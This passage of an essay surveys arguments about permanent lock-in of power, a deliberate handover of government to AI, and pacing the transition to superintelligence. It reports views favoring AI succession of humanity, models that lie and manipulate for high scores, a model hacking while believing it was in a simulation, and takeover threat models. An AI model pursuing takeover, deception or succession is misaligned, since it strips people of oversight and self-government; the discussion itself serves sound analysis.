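MacAskill also expects fewer surprises to disrupt the plans of those in power. The invention of printing helped Protestantism spread, but a technologically mature civilisation would have no major inventions left to upset the existing order. Its rulers could also use AI to predict the effects of their decisions and avoid the blunders that ended earlier regimes.

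A worldwide concentration of power would end competition between countries, another source of change. MacAskill thinks the results would probably be especially bad, because people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also never has to defend his opinions against people who disagree. MacAskill doesn't claim that a global dictatorship would settle every detail of the future, since the dictator might reconsider or give up power.

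The future could also become fixed without a dictator. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first can keep them. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would be enough to send small, very fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Space might therefore be divided up soon after an intelligence explosion. A first-come, first-served rule would favor the most powerful groups of the time, and a government auction would favor the richest.

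Shulman's reply to Bostrom about evolution among posthumans works best if settled systems are easy to defend. But easy defense would also make the first distribution of territory permanent, however unfair it was, so it would protect good values only if people with those values owned territory when settlement ended.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A new regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to never fall back.

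The outcome depends on how quickly the danger to the regime shrinks. Suppose the regime has a 20% chance of falling in its first term and halves that risk in each later term. The chance that it never falls is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65.

If the risk stays at 20% per term, the product falls to zero.

| Terms completed | Chance of survival if the risk halves each term | Chance of survival if the risk stays at 20% |
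|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 72% | 64% |
| 5 | 66% | 33% |
| 10 | 65% | 11% |
| 20 | 65% | 1% |

A regime can last forever only if its risks of falling in each term, added up over all its terms, come to a finite total. Even a risk that shrinks every term may be too high. If the risk were 20% divided by the term number, so that it was 10% in the second term and 4% in the fifth, the regime would have about a 22% chance of surviving a thousand terms and about a 5% chance of surviving a million, and it would be certain to fall eventually.

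In practice, some danger would probably remain that nobody could remove. If the risk of collapse were 1 in 10,000 per century, the regime would have about a 37% chance of surviving for a million years. It would eventually fall, but probably only after a period far longer than recorded history. Lengthening terms could also delay collapse for a very long time. If successive terms lasted 10, 20, 40 years and so on, a regime with a constant 20% risk of collapse per term would have an 11% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years.

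The calculation also suggests that resistance matters most early on. In the halving example, the regime has a 35% chance of ever falling, and 28 of those percentage points come from the first two terms. If opponents raised the initial risk to 50% and it still halved each term, the regime's chance of lasting forever would drop from 65% to 29%. After ten terms, there would be hardly any risk left for them to increase.

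Forethought's essay concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, because a group may only need to hold power until that technology arrives. MacAskill thinks it possible that America's founders have already locked in some of their liberal values this way, if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces.

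But a regime could also become less secure over time. Allies can fall out, and an attempt to tighten control can provoke the revolt it was meant to prevent. The halving is an assumption, and no government in history has managed it indefinitely. MacAskill's case depends on AI removing the causes of past failures, and on rulers wanting to use it and having enough time to do so.

### A third of the variance

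MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Let *V* be the value of the long-run future and *C* everything that happens this century. Then

Var(*V*) = E[Var(*V* | *C*)] + Var(E[*V* | *C*]).

The term E[Var(*V* | *C*)] is the uncertainty that will remain, on average, at the end of the century. The other term is the uncertainty that this century's events will resolve, which MacAskill estimates is about a third of the total.

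Suppose, for example, that the future will be either wonderful or worthless, with even odds. This century's events would reduce the variance by a third if they moved the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction. That would be a very large effect for one century to have on the rest of history, but the less likely outcome could still happen.

If less than half of the reduction comes from extinction and AI takeover, they account for less than a sixth of all the variance. The rest would come from the concentration of power, the design of new minds, the settlement of space and similar events. This is MacAskill's personal judgement, not the result of a model. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a shorter version of the essay, he writes that he is "not very confident" that these events will occur. The figure also depends on how one measures the value of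 a future, which is disputed.

### Does all influence wash out?

MacAskill wrote the essay to answer the objection that the effects of anything people do now will "wash out". On this view, even a dramatic political change eventually makes no predictable difference, because later events overwhelm it. Roman emperors and medieval popes tried to control the future, but their contemporaries could hardly have predicted how those efforts would affect people today. People who accept this view often make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent.

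MacAskill denies that extinction is so different. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both figures are exactly 50%, human extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time. So preventing extinction mostly affects who lives here. People who think it worthwhile must judge that a human future would be better than the alternatives, so they can't consistently dismiss all other comparisons between inhabited futures as hopeless. MacAskill makes the same point about AI takeover.

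This shows that many people who raise the objection apply it selectively. It doesn't refute someone who applies the objection to everything and concludes that even extinction has no predictable long-run effect on value. To answer them, MacAskill has to show that the future will be more stable than the past. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. Death, failed successions, new inventions and foreign wars have kept history from settling, and he expects technology to remove most of these disruptions.

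People acting now must also be able to tell whether a lasting effect will make the future better or worse. That seems fairly easy for a sadistic dictatorship, but much harder for a choice between two ways of dividing up the stars, even if the choice lasts forever. The mechanisms are therefore a good reason to think that some events this century could have permanent effects, but a weaker reason to think that people can predict which of those effects are good.

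*The Last Step*, an essay on a personal website, criticises the series to which MacAskill's essay belongs. It argues that physics determines which kinds of complex order can survive and that some systems of values destroy themselves, just as engineers can work out that some bridge designs will collapse. It says MacAskill nearly reached this conclusion. If the essay is right, some of the regimes he fears could not last. But many different regimes might still survive, and one that took a million years to destroy itself would do enormous harm first. The argument would support the wash-out objection only if nearly all stable societies were much alike.

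Finnveden and colleagues had already raised a similar possibility. If careful thinkers can discover moral truths, institutions that keep reflecting might end up with much the same aims wherever they began. The starting point would then matter mainly for institutions that refused to reflect. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that very few people might choose to build an institution they could not later change. MacAskill partly answers this point by arguing that rulers who secure only the next few decades at a time never have to decide to rule forever.

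### Locking in something good

An eternal dictatorship is possible only if the effects of institutions don't fade over time. In that case good institutions could last too, but they would need some of the same methods. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, and that some permanence may be necessary to keep bad values out. Even if the risk of a permanent tyranny were only 1% per century, one would be more likely than not to arise within 7,000 years.

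In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, it would be better to lock in open-minded, morally exploratory values than narrow ones, and that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better still. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) treats this passage as a sign of political obtuseness, which it links to a neglect of individual conscience. The political difficulty is that people seldom consider their own values narrow. MacAskill's later essay points out that a liberal might think it reckless to leave open the chance of a fascist takeover, while a fascist would think the same about a liberal one. Both would then have a reason to act before the other side could.

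Even a well-meaning group could make its mistakes permanent. If the most liberal governments of 1850 had been able to fix their constitutions forever, women in those countries might still be unable to vote. Finnveden and colleagues therefore prefer institutions that can be changed only by a few approved means, such as elections and moral reflection. Unlike in a dictatorship, people outside the ruling group could still correct its mistakes.

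However, a system that voters can abolish may not last. If they had a 1% chance of abolishing it in any decade, it would have only about a 50% chance of lasting 700 years. But if the constitution prohibited them from abolishing it, they would be stuck with its drafters' mistakes. A narrower aim would be to prohibit only changes that nobody could later reverse, and leave everything else to future voters. Finnveden and colleagues cite a similar suggestion from the philosopher Toby Ord, to lock in as little as possible. Someone would still have to decide which changes count as irreversible, and whoever did would be very powerful.

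*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AI, explains that constitutions restrain power by dividing it and deterring its abuse. It cites the Greek historian Polybius, who studied how the Roman Republic did this. The company documents that now guide AI behaviour do not meet that standard. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, published the criticism that Anthropic's constitution for Claude "is enlightened absolutism", because the company writes, interprets and enforces it and can change it at any time.

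An AGI that enforced a permanent constitution would solve only the last of these problems. Nobody could rewrite the document, but one system would still interpret and enforce it, and a thousand copies of that system would not check one another the way a court checks a president. Enforcement would be closer to a separation of powers if several groups with different interests each built their own AI, and none could act alone. Their systems would also be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. But the groups would have to agree to this arrangement before any of them was strong enough to refuse.

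## A deliberate handover to machines

A handover is the deliberate transfer of governing decisions from humans to AI systems. It differs from a dictatorship in which the ruler uses AI to keep power for himself, and from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control without anyone choosing that outcome. Some thinkers favor a handover because they see machines more capable than us as humanity's rightful heirs, and a few would accept those machines eventually replacing us altogether. By late 2026, leading AI companies were arguing in public about who wanted a handover.

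### The case for successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the classic case for a handover in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected supercomputers to match the computing power of a human brain by 2010 and personal computers to do so by 2030. Robots would eventually build their own successors, and culture would no longer depend on biology. People would benefit from the machines' work for a time, and then the machines would "seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. In *Robot* (1999) he concluded that people should give the machines "every advantage" and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

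Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, quoted that advice in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. He told his audience to embrace succession and prepare for it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel he gave an argument in four steps:

1. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole or decides how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
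3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that either AI or humans augmented by AI will succeed us. People can still choose whether to take pride in these successors as offspring or be horrified by them as strangers.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the market research firm Emerj, is more selective. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would "gladly prefer" to let it determine the future of life in humanity's place. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. Faggella fears that a race between companies would produce an unworthy successor, so he wants governments to coordinate.

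These writers make three claims that are easily confused: succession is inevitable, it would be good, and people should help it along. Elon Musk shows that someone can expect succession without wanting it. In a passage from Axios that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Musk expects superintelligence to make people "like pet Labradors", yet he backs brain implants that might let them keep up with it. Critics sometimes treat such predictions as plans. Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026) reports that the psychologist Geoffrey Miller accused the AI industry of seeing humans as a "biological 'bootloader'" for superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system. Musk had used the phrase in 2014, when he said he hoped humanity was not a bootloader.

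The claims also support one another less than they seem to. If succession were certain, people's help could change only its timing and form. If it depends on their help, it isn't certain, and they need a reason other than inevitability to help.

### Is it inevitable?

Sutton's first step is hard to dispute, and even Dean Ball, a prominent opponent of succession who works at OpenAI, agrees with it. In an earlier essay quoted by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, Ball wrote that there is no "we" who decides where AI is going and that "History does not unfold by show of hands." Yet he thinks people can avoid losing control. Even without a common ruler, governments have sometimes stopped a technology, as most have with the cloning of human beings. AI is harder to stop because it could bring far more money and military power.

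Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a technology determines its own future. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. But they write that they don't know what would come after the world they describe, so they don't rule out machines succeeding humans in the long run.

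Even if every step of Sutton's argument is right, his conclusion covers augmented humans as well as machines. A society of augmented people might govern itself much as people do now. The outcomes he calls inevitable therefore include much more than AI replacing humanity, and most of them would not require a handover.

### Would the successors' world be worth having?

MacAskill's point that human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty also applies to an AI takeover. In his Forethought essay, he writes that AI that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation. Anyone who calls this a long-run loss must judge the machines' civilisation worse than a human one, as MacAskill suspects most readers do.

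Let *H* be the long-run value of a future that humans control and *M* the value of one that machines control. Reducing the chance of a takeover by one percentage point then gains

0.01 × (*H* − *M*).

If *M* is zero, the gain is 1% of *H*. If *M* is nine-tenths of *H*, the gain is 0.1% of *H*, and if *M* is larger than *H*, the gain is negative. Supporters of succession in effect think *M* could be at least as large as *H*. This calculation leaves out what happens to people now alive, and one can condemn killing eight billion of them without a theory of the far future.

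On many views, *M* would be close to zero if the machines felt nothing. Scientists have no agreed test for machine consciousness, and asking the machines doesn't help much, because systems trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not they have any. Someone might still value the knowledge or beauty that unfeeling machines produced, but it is hard to see why that would justify replacing people who can enjoy both.

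Suppose there is a 50% chance that the machines would be conscious, and a 50% chance that conscious machines would pursue something worthwhile. If their civilisation would be worth nothing otherwise, it has a 25% chance of being valuable, and it would then have to be worth four times as much as a human future for the handover to match that future in expected value. An advocate might accept the gamble, since machines could be far more numerous than people and perhaps far happier. But there is little reason to take it now. Hendrycks estimates that slower AI development would lose at most a few galaxies a year, so even someone who hopes for a vast machine civilisation could spend a century studying consciousness first with little loss. This supports Faggella's caution and counts against helping succession along before anyone knows what the successors would be like.

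Conscious successors could still have terrible values. Moravec and Sutton compare them to children, but parents can usually trust their children because they share a biology and years of family life. The comparison fits today's AI better than it fitted the robots of 1988, because today's models are trained on human text. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who says this training gives models a fairly good understanding of human values. But models can understand those values without caring about them. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that later training produces models that lie to and manipulate people to get high scores.

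That leaves the possibility of successors who are conscious, kind and better at governing than we are. Anyone who thinks self-government is valuable only for its results should welcome them. The columnist Ezra Klein tests this view with an imaginary bargain in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his New York Times essay. Americans can press a red button that makes China far more powerful than every other country. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, but they can never take control back. Klein thinks many AI developers hope for a more extreme version of this deal, with AI in China's place.

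People who refuse to press the button may care about self-government for its own sake, or they may not trust a foreign rival to keep its side of the bargain. The example doesn't show which motive they have. If they still refused after seeing proof that the ruler would be kind, that would be better evidence that they value self-government for its own sake. Nobody can offer such proof about a future AI, so in practice both motives count against pressing the button.

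### "The silent consensus"

Critics now call the plan to let AI take charge "handoverism". Much of the recent argument began with Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and previously advised the White House on AI. He adapted a lecture he gave at Harvard on 22 October 2026 into OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which sets out his own views, not the company's. Ball argues that the technology industry has plenty of ideas about what to build but hardly any attractive ones about how society would be run afterwards. He says the most common idea, which people seldom state openly, is that humans will lose their primacy. He allows that machines might hold humans in high regard and share their wealth with them. He also allows that a few people might keep all the power, or that everyone might lose it.

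The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* gives a critical account of Ball's lecture. According to the magazine, Ball argued that humans built civilisation, and that this history justifies their continued control of it. He said AI systems may join the conversation but must recognise it as a human one, and he called this "human chauvinism". The magazine replied that Ball had no account of virtue or value to make human rule worth defending. It also objected that his remedies, which included restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, could create a monopoly.

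The argument from history has a further weakness. If building a civilisation gives its builders the right to run it, machines that did most of the building for the next thousand years could claim the same right. Ball's earlier argument doesn't have this problem. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth would be worth the long-run loss of individual autonomy. He also proposed that any high-stakes AI action affecting bystanders' safety or property should be traceable to a responsible human or an organisation that humans control.

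How widespread the silent consensus is remains hard to tell because, by Ball's own account, its supporters seldom state it. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who wrote that it is "easy to be against handoff in principle". Roon added that organisations, whatever their original goals, end up helping to bring about the machine world and giving more of themselves to it. In the same post, the writer Ruxandra Teslo says that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. These remarks suggest that some insiders see a handover as unavoidable, but they don't show how many want one.

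### The accusation against Anthropic

On 25 November Axios reported that a view common inside Anthropic had alarmed executives at rival companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, unnamed sources told Axios that some employees associated with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had come to agree that humans would and should safely hand over authority to AI rather than fight to keep it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had both recently voiced public support for human control. Competitors also worried privately that talk of ceding control would increase political opposition to AI. Everyone in this dispute therefore had a commercial reason to appear to side with humanity, and Mowshowitz suspects that the criticism came largely from OpenAI.

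Anthropic disputed the report. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, a spokesperson told Axios that Claude is trained not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called the idea that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI "absurd".

Amodei then gave an argument against government by AI that doesn't depend on how good the AI is. Since ancient Greece, he wrote, defenders of autocracy have claimed that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He says the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Wisdom doesn't give a king the right to rule, so this is a strong reply to people who think sufficiently intelligent machines would earn that right.

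The argument is less decisive if a majority freely votes for AI to govern, because the handover would then begin with the kind of democratic decision Amodei wants. One possible answer is that a generation has the right to choose its own rulers but not to take that choice away from later generations. This principle would rule out a permanent handover, even one backed by a large majority, but allow a temporary one.

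Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raises a different objection, that a legitimate democratic process would start with the question of whether to build AGI at all. Nobody has held such a vote. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's principles, but the company decided what to do with their answers. In a CBS interview, Amodei suggested that democratic governments might jointly oversee the technology after "the work of years", although he has written that powerful AI could arrive within a year. If both timescales are right, voters would get their say only after the most important decision had been made. That is a serious problem for Amodei's position, though it doesn't show that he secretly favours rule by AI.

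Obsolete also cites a slide from several years ago, made public during litigation, in which Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase appears in a list of questions about the future, and one old slide is weak evidence of what a company plans now. Mowshowitz checked Amodei's public statements and found they matched his denial.

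### Does anyone have a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz summarised posts by several researchers who joined the argument. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, disavowed the silent consensus. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warned about the risks of a handover and asked for reports that would show governments how far companies had automated AI development.

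Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, proposed the most specific alternative. He wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI. Trustworthy systems would stay ahead of untrustworthy ones and use their lead to keep the others too weak to endanger the world. Barak doesn't think the current path leads to this outcome. His plan would need a limit on the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

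Mowshowitz concludes that no AI company has a better plan than a handover. Every alternative he has seen either leads to something worse or is unstable. The only exception he recognises is not building superintelligent AI. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball gives one reason why the alternatives might be unstable. He argues that if human involvement only slows a company down, competition will push its managers and owners to give up control.

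The public evidence supports the claim that companies have no stable alternative. Barak admits that his proposal lacks an essential part, and Amodei appeals to democracy without describing an institution that could govern superintelligence. But Mowshowitz hasn't shown that no such institution could exist. A ban on superintelligence would also have to survive competition, because a country that broke it might gain a lot. A treaty strong enough to enforce the ban might also be able to enforce some other rule that keeps people in charge.

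### Tasks, research and government

CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports Amodei's complaint that the debate confuses letting AI do more work with letting it govern. A person can let AI write an entire program without giving it any say over the law. Handing over AI research is more dangerous than handing over most other work, because it affects which systems people will later have to control.

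| What people delegate | How they could take it back | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks such as driving or programming | Use another system or do the work themselves | They have lost the skills, or can't stop the service without a disaster |
| AI research | Return to an older model and repeat the work under supervision | The older model has the same flaw, or rivals won't wait |
| Government | Vote, go to court or order the AI to step down | The AI controls the police and army, and no longer has to obey |

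Taking back a task requires someone to notice that it is going wrong. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day, of which ten are harmful, and people check a random 1% of them. Even if they recognise every harmful decision they check, they will find only about one every ten days, after about a hundred have gone through. That delay may be acceptable for film recommendations, but it would be much too long if each harmful decision released a dangerous chemical.

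A mistake in AI research can affect every later model. If each new generation has a 95% chance of keeping the goals its developers intended, the chance that ten generations in a row do so is about 60%. Human reviewers could raise that to about 78% by catching and repairing half the failures, but only while they still understood the work.

Researchers nevertheless have a good reason to delegate some of it. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, because they thought people wouldn't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team later collapsed, but according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Leike still hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it better than they would. The researcher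 Joe Carlsmith also considers automating this work crucial, and Ryan Greenblatt says companies fear that without it humanity will get "left in the dust".

Leike can therefore oppose handing government over to machines while supporting a handover of research, but the two are connected. If people can't check the automated researcher's work, it will in practice determine the goals of later systems. Amodei acknowledges part of this danger, writing that AI is an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but that people may not be able to trust its results. Anthropic had also said in early November that it didn't expect Claude to be able to build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

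A country could begin by handing power to an AI for a fixed term. The AI might run the budget for five years, after which its mandate would lapse unless voters renewed it. While people could still dismiss it, the AI would be much like a very powerful manager. But five years might be long enough for the country to forget how to manage without the AI, or for the AI to influence the voters who must judge it, and either could make the handover hard to reverse. An AGI-enforced constitution that nobody could amend would make the handover irreversible by design.

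### What a safe handover would require, and who could check

The AI would need to have the goals people thought it had, and keep them once it held power. Senior researchers at the companies building it say they can't yet ensure this. According to Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that no company has sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring.

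Others are more optimistic because they expect to learn by trial and error. Leike told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models, and Garriga-Alonso argued that developers can fail many times and still be all right. This is a good reason for confidence about systems people can switch off or retrain, but a much weaker one for confidence about a permanent handover, because people might be unable to correct even the first serious failure.

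Independent auditors could check some of this if companies let them in, and Altman has committed to having them monitor OpenAI's conduct. Auditors would need to look inside the systems, since good behaviour during a test may not last. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes an Anthropic model that hacked another company while wrongly believing it was in a simulation, and an OpenAI model that hacked while fully aware of what it was doing. An auditor who saw only the attacks might miss this difference. Auditors also make mistakes, as when Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a frontier model.

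People would probably also need AI to help with the audits, and that AI would itself need to be checked. Using systems from several developers would make it less likely that all of them had the same flaw. This approach would work best if people could still verify at least some of the results themselves.

If the machines replaced people rather than just governing them, someone would also have to establish that the machines were conscious and had lives worth living, which no auditor can do today.

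Consent is easier to check, because countries can already hold referendums and have courts rule on whether they were fair. But one country's voters can't consent for everyone else, and they would need a real chance to say no. *Obsolete* accepts that AI might become so good at surgery that letting humans operate would be unethical. It still sees a great difference between individuals choosing to hand over particular decisions and "a tiny group of technologists making that choice for everyone—permanently".

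Finally, a well-meaning AI government would have to compete successfully with less scrupulous rivals, or it might come under the same pressure to abandon its values that humans faced. Simulations could test how it responded to threats its designers had thought of, but the people who approved the handover would have to trust its response to any others.

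## A deliberately paced transition

A safe handover would require audits, research and consent, all of which take time. Some writers therefore want people to control how fast the transition happens and which technologies arrive first. Such control could prevent many of the failures described so far, but a slowdown can also fail permanently, either because it never ends or because of what people build to enforce it.

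### The order of technologies

In 2002 Bostrom doubted that anyone could fully enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban can be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a few illegal factories do limited damage, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be terminal. He thought people had more influence over how soon each technology arrives, and in what order. His policy of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

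He put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. Humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and once it existed it could help with other dangers by advising governments and shortening the period in which dangerous nanobots exist but defences against them don't. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception to this was for people who think superintelligence should come from uploaded humans, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

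His later book *Superintelligence* adds that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. To illustrate the argument about order, suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk if people face it alone but only 1% if a superintelligence helps them. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then about 79% (0.8 × 0.99) if superintelligence comes first and 72% (0.9 × 0.8) if nanotechnology does.

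This assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it comes. If researchers used the extra years to bring its risk below 12%, it would be better to develop nanotechnology first. The case for early superintelligence therefore depends on how much a delay would reduce that risk.

Sorting technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones can also be difficult. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, since it makes regulations easier to enforce. In the same paper, he wrote that advanced surveillance could make a repressive world government impossible to overthrow.

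### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's book distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows the longer a condition lasts. For instance, the longer countries keep large nuclear arsenals, the more likely they are to eventually use them. A step risk arises once, when people make a particular transition, such as launching the first superintelligence. Delaying that transition adds to the state risk, but it may reduce the step risk if people use the time to prepare.

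Suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.2% a year, and launching superintelligence today would carry a step risk of 20%. If people wait 20 years, the chance of avoiding disaster in the meantime is 0.998²⁰, or about 96%, so the wait costs about 4%. If research has reduced the step risk to 14% by then, the overall chance of survival is

0.96 × 0.86 ≈ 83%,

compared with 80% for launching at once. The wait is worthwhile, other things equal, as long as it brings the step risk below about 16.7%. But if the state risk were 0.5% a year, the same wait would lower the chance of survival to 78%.

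Waiting is worthwhile only while the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly state risk. In the first example, if research kept reducing the step risk at the same proportional rate, the best time to launch would be after about 38 years, when the step risk would be about 10%.

Nobody has measured either kind of risk well enough to use the formula with confidence. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom judged the state risks before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. It raises the possible objection that whatever explains the absence of visible alien civilisations could be a state risk that people underestimate. Misaligned AI would be a poor explanation for this absence, because it could itself spread through space. But intelligent life may be rare, so the absence doesn't show that waiting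 is dangerous.

Waiting alone also doesn't make a launch safer. If companies paused training but kept buying chips, the first one to resume could advance faster than any project had before. The step risk might then be higher than it was before the pause.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a much longer delay in *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security*, a post that quotes the book, lists his three phases: reaching existential security, the "long reflection", and achieving humanity's potential. Existential security means that existential risk is low and stays low. During the long reflection, people would work out what kind of future is best before taking any large-scale, irreversible action.

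Safety has to come first because state risk accumulates over time. At 0.2% a year, humanity would have only about a 14% chance of surviving a thousand-year reflection. To keep the total risk over that period to about 1%, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

A trustworthy superintelligence might provide that safety, but it might also make a long reflection unnecessary by doing centuries of philosophy in a short time. People would then have to trust its conclusions about their own values, as they would in a handover. A long reflection would also require stopping impatient groups from acting before it ended. If one group launched fast probes, it could claim distant star systems while everybody else was still discussing how to use them. The long reflection may therefore need something close to a singleton, though perhaps one that could only prevent irreversible acts.

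### Commitments that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests a smaller way to keep options open, which is to have major new laws and institutions expire, for example after 20 years, unless people renew them. Expiry dates matter more if AI could enforce commitments indefinitely. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

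MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. The interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks expiry dates are most useful for questions where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights AI systems should have, who may use resources in space, and how to govern a project to build AGI.

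Calendar time may be a poor measure of how long temporary laws should last. If AI systems think 50 times as fast as people, they would do as much thinking during a 20-year law as a person would in 1,000 years. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead.

An expiry date is also weaker than it sounds if renewal is easy. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, a 20-year law will last 200 years on average. And if the institution that is due to expire controls the renewal vote, the date offers no protection.

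### Who dies while humanity waits

The survival calculation leaves out people who die during the delay. In 2002 Bostrom left open whether a smooth transition that came too late for almost everyone now alive would count as a disaster. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out what follows if only the interests of living people count.

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when

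(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can improve the odds, so Bostrom next supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. His results, when he values all years of life equally, include these:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay if the risk is now 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
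|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when research is very slow, because waiting gains little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. Long delays make sense only when research moves at a moderate pace and the initial risk is high.

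The same model gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *g* the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *g*).

If research reduces the risk of extinction by 10% a year, people would accept a risk of about 19%. If the risk started at 20%, they would wait eight months for it to fall to that level.

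Someone who cares only whether humanity survives would use the state risk of 0.2% a year instead of the individual death rate. With the same research and starting risk, they would wait about 22 years, until that risk had fallen below 2%. The two people could agree on every fact about AI safety and still disagree about how long to wait, mostly because one counts the deaths of individuals and the other counts only the end of humanity.

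The results also depend on how people value time. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. Discounting future years by 3% a year makes a 29-year wait best. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again.

### Fast to AGI, then a pause

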